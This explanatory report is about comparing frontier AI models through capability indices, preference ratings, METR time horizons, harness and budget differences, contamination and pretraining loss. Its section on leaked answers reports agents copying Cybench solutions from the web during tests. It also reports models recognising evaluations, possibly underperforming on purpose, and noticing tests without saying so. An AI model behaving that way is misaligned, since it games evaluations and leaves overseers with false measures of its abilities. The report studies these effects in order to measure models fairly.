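Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to tell if one is ahead, because the models share much of the uncertainty. All scores are relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have fixed values and so no interval. GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, has an interval of only 2.3 points. Intervals widen farther from these two anchors, partly because the data don't determine exactly how much to stretch the scale. Changing the stretch would move Fable 5 and Opus 5 up or down together without changing which is ahead.

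The Bayesian version takes this into account. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of the several thousand sets of values in which its capability is higher. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The 72% figure leaves a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 is ahead. It doesn't mean that Astra would do better on 72% of tasks.

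These probabilities also assume that the formula is right and that the benchmarks are a fair sample of what matters. Differences in test setup add errors that the calculation can only treat as noise. Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent ones. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for benchmarks. If they do, the index understates the lead of closed models.

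### Ratings from human votes

Preference leaderboards replace the benchmark with a vote. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The usual way to turn such votes into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, often on the Elo scale familiar from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400)).

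A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. The mathematics is almost the same as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of the benchmark, so a third model can again link two that have never been compared directly.

Like ECI, and unlike a single benchmark, these ratings have no maximum. They also have a technical advantage over ECI, because a gap of a given size always means the same odds of winning a vote. But those odds measure what people prefer. On an easy prompt, both answers may be correct, and the vote then depends on tone, length and layout. On a hard one, many voters can't tell which answer is correct. A 100-point lead could therefore mean that a model is more capable or that it is more agreeable. This makes votes much more useful to a company choosing a chatbot than to a regulator worried about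 dangerous abilities. ECI leaves these leaderboards out because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, rather than because they measure preference.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time people need for a task as the measure of its difficulty. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For each AI model it then fits the curve

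chance of success = σ(slope × (log of the time horizon − log of the human time)).

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length should complete about 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This formula also comes from item response theory, but the task difficulties come from timing people, whereas ECI infers them from the scores of other models. That gives the scale a unit anyone can understand, though a task that takes one programmer two hours may take another four.

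The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a line relating their capability score to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation. The fitted relation was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

which gives about three hours for GPT-5. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks shared enough models with METR to allow the same analysis, and the median one explained 62%. In ECI terms, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fit this reasonably well. The horizon went from 293 to 719 minutes, slightly more than a doubling, and ECI rose by five points.

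Time horizons have a ceiling, because the curve can only be fitted if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached that ceiling, with METR putting its horizon at 16 hours or more and the interval at 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of this interval is 6.5 times the bottom, and horizons double about every four months, so the interval spans nearly a year of progress. It also includes METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the test couldn't clearly establish that Mythos Preview was better. METR can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but someone then has to spend days or weeks on each one to measure how long it takes a human. Adding a harder benchmark to ECI doesn't require timing people.

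Forecasts based on horizons are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four differently shaped trends fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed four times out of five, are wrong by about a factor of ten.

### Uneven abilities behind one number

A single score can hide the fact that two models are better at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on Epoch AI's separate indices for these two fields. The scores date from shortly after Astra's release, when its general score was 166.

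| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Epoch AI puts the specialized indices on the same scale as the general one. Astra's mathematics score of 170 means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 170. Fable 5.1 would have been a better choice for programming, although the later Bayesian estimate gave Astra a 99% chance of being more capable overall.

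Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different things.

They reply that benchmarks are nevertheless strongly correlated. Giving each model one capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two combinations of skills explained most of the variation among models. The first was close to the single capability score. Burnham called the second, which combines strong programming with weak vision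 and mathematics, "Claudiness".

This is good evidence that a general score is meaningful across several years of models, but weaker evidence that it is meaningful for rivals released in the same month. Nearly everything about AI models improved between 2023 and 2025, and any two measures that rise over time will be correlated. Current leaders differ little in general capability, so their differences in specialized capabilities matter relatively more. The benchmarks also resemble each other, since many test mathematics, programming or reasoning. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees.

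### Gaps with no natural unit

Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, meaning that in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This holds only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. The logistic curve is a conventional choice, and other S-shaped curves could fit the data about as well.

In the linking example, the choice of curve changes the gaps between the models. The logistic curve puts B one unit ahead of A, and C one unit ahead of B. Suppose scores instead follow the asymmetric curve score = 1 − e^(−eˣ), where x is again capability minus difficulty. The same scores of 73% and 88% on X, and 50% and 73% on Y, then put B 0.48 units ahead of A and C 0.64 units ahead of B, so C's lead over B is a third larger than B's lead over A. The order of the models stays the same, and the four scores give no reason to prefer either curve.

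Time horizons have this problem too, even though hours are a real unit. Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 426, more than the 293 that represent all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Few people would say that one model update was a bigger advance than everything before it. On a logarithmic scale, the step is similar in size to many others. Whether capability is growing steadily or exponentially therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as on the models.

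Any reasonable curve gives nearly the same ranking of models, but the choice of curve matters a great deal for claims about the speed of progress, because those claims compare the sizes of gaps at different times.

### One acceleration or several?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions against later data. On ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. In the September data, the best model's ECI rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points per year for non-reasoning models.

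Epoch AI treats this as a single break for the whole industry. Companies may instead have sped up separately, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026. The main evidence for a separate acceleration at Anthropic comes from AECI, the company's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks and isn't on the same scale as the public one. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3 by the time of Mythos Preview, depending on where it placed the break.

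Epoch AI's public scores allow a comparison by developer, but they don't include Mythos Preview. The table gives the highest score each developer's models had reached by the end of August each year.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 129.1 | 150.0 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 121.1 | 130.0 | 144.4 | 162.5 |
| Google | 114.7 | 127.2 | 145.8 | 157.1 |

All three developers gained more in the second year than in the first, which fits a shared change. In the six months to the end of February 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic released their first reasoning models, OpenAI's best score rose by 13.6 points and Anthropic's by 11.8. In the third year, the annual gain fell from 21 points to 12 at OpenAI and from 19 to 11 at Google, but rose from 14 to 18 at Anthropic. The public scores support a common jump around the end of 2024. They give weaker support for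 a later acceleration at Anthropic alone, because the increase from 14 to 18 is small compared with the intervals of the models involved.

Anthropic's later gains may also reflect a larger model instead of faster progress. On AECI, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above it. A general improvement in how Anthropic develops models would probably have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless most of its development came before the improvement. Mythos Preview costs more than Opus and is probably larger, so a one-time increase in scale is a plausible explanation. Outsiders can't test this without knowing the models' sizes.

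The common jump could be partly an effect of measurement. Many benchmarks introduced around 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models improved most. An index that adds such benchmarks would show an acceleration even if other abilities improved at the old rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because software can check answers automatically. Its fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

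Ho and colleagues' method instead placed the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This fell just short of the doubling they had required for a detection. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

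Fable 5.2 is the latest possible sign of a new acceleration. Extending Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models to 9 November gives about 168 points, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. However, the forecast uses the older version of the index. The revision changed scores by one point on average, and a change of that size could move Fable 5.2 clearly inside the range or outside it.

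## How test conditions change a capability ranking

A capability index treats differences between test setups as noise. That works if the differences sometimes help one developer and sometimes another, but a difference that always favours the same developer doesn't average out. Anyone comparing two developers' scores therefore has to check how the testers obtained them.

### Five conditions that have to match

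Costa treats a benchmark result as an observation that depends on the test and the procedure as well as on the model. In simplified form,

score = f(capability; benchmark version, software, inference budget, scorer) + error.

Two scores show a difference in capability only if everything else in the parentheses is the same. The formula also holds only if neither model has seen the answers, so there are five conditions to check.

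| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Both models faced the same questions, from the same release and the same public or private subset |
| Tools and surrounding software | Both had the same tools, instructions and memory between steps |
| Inference budget | Both could spend the same number of tokens, or the same time or money |
| Scorer | The same software tests, people or AI judge marked both |
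| Leaked questions | Neither model met the answers in training or could look them up |

The scoring method is a test condition that is easy to overlook. On SWE-bench Verified, software tests decide whether a model has solved a programming problem. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass those tests, so a pass rate can't be compared with a rate of accepted solutions. When an AI model scores the answers, switching to a different scoring model can change the scores of identical answers, according to research that Costa cites.

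Inference budgets matter most for agents, which can keep working on a task for as long as the tester lets them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave frontier models large budgets on tests that included cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics, and found that fixed budgets can understate what agents can do. The choice of budget can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks with a million tokens per task and 55% with ten million, while model B solves 45% and 70%. Raising the budget turns A's five-point lead into a 15-point lead for B.

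Models tested under different conditions can sometimes still be compared. If the higher-scoring model had the worse conditions, its lead is probably real, but if it had the better conditions, the scores aren't enough to determine which model is more capable.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tests AI models with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what the model remembers from one step to the next.

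ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features a developer has built for managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, this harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older parts of the conversation.

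In November 2026 the choice of harness decided which of the two leading developers came out ahead.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The Standard scores appear in two November 2026 articles by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The higher scores are in ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't label the harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only that harness and Standard.

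Fable 5.2 leads by about nine points on the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two on the other harness. Comparing one model's Standard score with the other model's score on the second harness produces much larger but meaningless gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the second harness is 21 points above Fable 5.2's Standard score, and Fable 5.2's 97.7% on the second harness is 27 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score.

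Both columns are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a paying customer gets, though scores of 98% and 100% are too near the maximum to separate the models well. The Standard harness separates them better, but it partly measures how well a model takes notes.

ARC Prize's fuller results for GPT-6 Astra (the September version) show how the harness also changes the effect of the inference budget. The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model reasons before each answer.

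| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

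Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. More effort also tended to make the whole test cheaper, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. Fixing the effort setting therefore doesn't fix the amount of money spent, or vice versa, and "the same inference budget" can mean either.

In July 2026, OpenAI complained about the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

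Publishing both scores has not prevented confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its summary of results without naming the harness. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, makes the opposite mistake by attributing the score to the harness alone. If ARC Prize kept its standard setup the same between July and September, the harness can't explain the rise in OpenAI's score on that setup from 7.8% to 62.7%. It can explain the rest of the apparent jump to 99.9%.

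### Anthropic's ranking of its own models and OpenAI's

AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, also compares models tested under different conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in the results Kaplan published in December 2026. But as 机器之心 points out, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

| Model | Month (2026) | AECI | Public? |
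|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 174.6 | Yes |
| Anthropic internal model | August | 175.8 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 | Yes |
| Anthropic internal model | September | 181.8 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 176.4 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 | Yes |
| Anthropic internal model | November | 186.3 | No |

The three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is small. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about an AECI chart that METR published, dprkay (2026) uses a trend of about 29 points a year, which makes three points equal to between five and six weeks of progress. Fable 5.2 also had the better test conditions, so the gap is weak evidence that it is more capable. Epoch AI's public index ranks the two models joint first.

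The choice of benchmarks may favour Claude too. Anthropic built AECI on Epoch AI's code. It fits AECI to about 300 models, mostly from public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public data overlap only slightly, so an error in the few results that link them could shift one group of models relative to the other. Anthropic's researchers presumably use the internal benchmarks to guide their work, which would raise Claude's scores on them even if nobody intended it.

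Claude Opus 5.5's ranking suggests that test conditions matter. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, but on AECI, Opus 5.5 is one point ahead of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The two results could differ because of the configuration, the benchmarks or chance. Anthropic could partly settle this by publishing scores for Claude in its public configuration.

### Models that no public ranking includes

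Anthropic's internal model from November scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, more than twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, but Anthropic has no AECI score for it. So nobody outside the two companies can say which has the more capable model, even if the public rankings are accurate.

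At 29 points a year, 6.9 points is almost three months of progress. This delay would do little harm to a ranking of developers if it were the same for all of them. But if two developers progress equally fast, and one releases its models after a month while the other waits four, the second would appear about seven points behind on AECI's scale.

Outside evaluators sometimes see a model before the public does. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before publishing them on 9 November. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgment mainly on the model's strong performance on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

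Even this kind of test may not measure the model customers later use. METR tested a snapshot that it calls Model 3 Early. METR's chart lists this snapshot and another internal model under the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. The two scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. A comparison between developers should therefore name the snapshot as well as the model.

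METR later had much more access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't use the redacted evidence to build their own ranking.

### An audit of the public record

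Costa tried to forecast AI progress from public data but found that the data didn't fit together well enough. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa looked for systems with both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

| | Compute estimate only | METR horizon only | Both |
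|---|---|---|---|
| 35 open-weight systems | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 closed systems | 1 | 19 | 7 |

Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute figure and a METR time horizon, so rankings by the two measures can be checked against each other only for those seven. All seven are closed, come from a limited period, and weren't chosen to represent different developers or designs. The record has no METR horizon for any open-weight model, so it can't be used to test whether open-weight models achieve more or less per unit of compute than closed ones.

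The record also depends heavily on one source. Of 71 quantitative findings, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. If METR's tasks suit one company's models, all 52 results will be biased in that company's favour, and little else in the record would reveal the problem.

The 52 results probably contain less independent information than 52 separate measurements would. METR has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 of the systems, which would account for all 52 results. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so one isn't independent evidence for the other.

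However, Costa chose systems partly because they had the data needed for the forecast, which favoured those METR had tested, so the 73% doesn't measure METR's share of all AI testing. Someone ranking models can also use the much larger sets of scores behind capability indexes, though many of these have the mismatches described above.

Changing the benchmark version can also change the measured gaps between models. METR revised its test from version 1.0 to 1.1, and seven systems have results on both. Costa plotted the logarithms of their new horizons against those of the old ones and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At the slope Costa found, a twofold gap between two models' horizons on the old version becomes about 2.3-fold on the new one, and an eightfold gap becomes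 about twelvefold.

This stretching doesn't change the order of models if all the results come from one version, but mixing versions can. Suppose the two versions agree on a horizon of one hour. A model with a horizon of eight hours on version 1.0 would then be expected to have one of about 12.3 hours on version 1.1. If a rival had only been tested on version 1.1 and scored ten hours, it would appear to lead by ten to eight, although it was behind.

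The size of the stretch is uncertain because it is estimated from only seven systems. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems tested on both versions. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, so random errors in them would tend to make the estimated slope too low.

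### How CAISI compares models from different countries

A single organization can avoid these mismatches by testing all the models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this for American and Chinese models. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI controlled the agent software and set the inference budget in weighted tokens, as Costa describes. Weighting counts some kinds of token more than others, presumably because they cost more. CAISI also reported costs and included tasks it had kept private.

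CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It combined results across 16 benchmarks and 35 models, using a method based on item response theory. On its scale, a 400-point difference corresponds to ten times the odds of solving a task.

In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June. These are some of the results, in percent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

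| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (software attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
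| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar on cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its ranking also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 trails all three American models by wide margins on PortBench but is level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond.

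CAISI adjusts its test setup for each model, because identical conditions can put one at a disadvantage. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommends, and for the mathematics tests it used Z.ai's prompt, which asks for answers in a particular format. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. On one of the tests, a drop of that size would move GLM-5.2 from second of five to last if the other models needed no such help. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in the shorter number format that Z.ai appears to use for customers. To check the setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

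The models' safeguards weren't matched either. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, switched off. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and customers could get less from the American ones with safeguards on. The mismatch probably didn't put GLM-5.2 at much of a disadvantage, since it refused no requests in a separate run of ten ExploitBench tasks.

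CAISI's scores can be compared with one another but not with those that developers publish. Its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on its own version of that test, so the difference can't all be credited to the newer model.

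Later in July, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AISI published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The American models are unnamed, so the result doesn't show how Kimi K3 compares with any particular rival.

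### Leaked answers and recognized tests

Contamination means that a model has been exposed to a benchmark's questions or answers before the test, usually in its training data. It raises scores without raising ability. The usual sign is a much lower score on new or private questions than on public ones of similar difficulty. ARC Prize guards against this by reporting record scores only on question sets it doesn't publish, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains.

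CAISI's two programming tests show why it can be hard to tell whether a model has seen a public test's questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-bench Verified and five times as high on the private PortBench, as one would expect if GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so its lead was no larger on the private one. PortBench may suit GPT-5.5, and the two tests measure different programming skills.

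Agents with internet access can also find answers during the test, and this leaves clearer evidence. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes CAISI's review of agent logs. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the web and one in which o3 had. It found none for the other models it reviewed, including several from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If a model attempted each challenge once, solving three more would raise its score by 7.5 percentage points. CAISI ran repeated attempts, so the effect was probably smaller, but it would have favoured OpenAI's models.

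A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and in a capability test it could hold back and look weaker than it is. METR researchers examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. In November 2026 they reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that holds back only when it suspects an alignment test would still get an accurate capability score.

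Test awareness is harder to detect than a looked-up answer. Testers can count how often a model remarks that it may be in a test, but a model can notice without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, relays the company's finding that Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a measure of such remarks. Other analyses suggested that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. A stronger check is to give the model the same task in a more realistic setting and see whether its score changes.

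## Comparing developers by pretraining loss

Many of these problems arise because testers give a finished model tools, instructions and a budget, none of which is needed to measure pretraining loss. After pretraining, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen and records how well it predicts each token. OpenAI and Anthropic long kept these figures secret, but both published them in late 2026, and their chief scientists disagree about how to use them.

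### How loss works

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.80. Loss is measured in nats, units of information like bits but based on natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so log-perplexity is the same number as the loss. In this example perplexity is about 2.2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

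Pretraining consists of predicting tokens, so a developer can measure loss as soon as that stage ends, before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss must have a floor above zero, because no model can predict every token a writer will type with certainty, but nobody knows where that floor is.

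### Pachocki's case for a common measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing for perplexity as "a metric to compare between model developers and inform shared safety standards". OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own source code held out of training. The first two figures below come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and the others from 机器之心.

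| OpenAI model | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which follows from the loss. For scale, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that identifying one token takes about 16 bits of information for a model that has learned nothing, and about 11 bits for one that has learned only how common each token is. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 nats is about 1.1 bits.

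Pachocki argues that loss has served as the same measure for years and that new abilities have appeared as it fell. Fluent conversation appeared at GPT-3.5's loss, useful step-by-step reasoning at GPT-4's, and large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. After OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further important abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them.

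Developers would therefore agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. None would cross a limit until methods for understanding and monitoring models had reached a named milestone, such as the development of a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The developers would then set the next limit.

Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, which makes the match less impressive than it sounds. Mowshowitz relays a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over the same years, so the series can't show how much pretraining contributed. KIberblick mentions a January 2026 preprint in which Google DeepMind researchers found that lower perplexity doesn't automatically make a model better.

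Researchers can also predict benchmark results directly from training compute, without using loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law works for this when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. But this method requires compute figures that closed developers withhold, so it can't replace loss for comparing them.

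### The break in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR released *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It examines 13 OpenAI models and fits two straight lines to their losses, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the second rate, loss would fall from GPT-4.5's level to GPT-6.2 Astra's within nine months. If the internal model's successors kept to that rate, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 about two and a half months after November, compared with nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate.

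The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Loss didn't decline steadily in the earlier period. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

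A stall of that length suggests an ordinary explanation, which gw (2026) treats as the default in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in much the same way. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, its rate of improvement should eventually drop back towards roughly that average, but the data end too early to check.

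The break could also be partly a measurement artefact, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. He also worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 in the new tokens, and GPT-4o would have improved by about 5% instead of less than 1%. An error like this would hide progress in 2024 and make the later break look sharper. It couldn't produce the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

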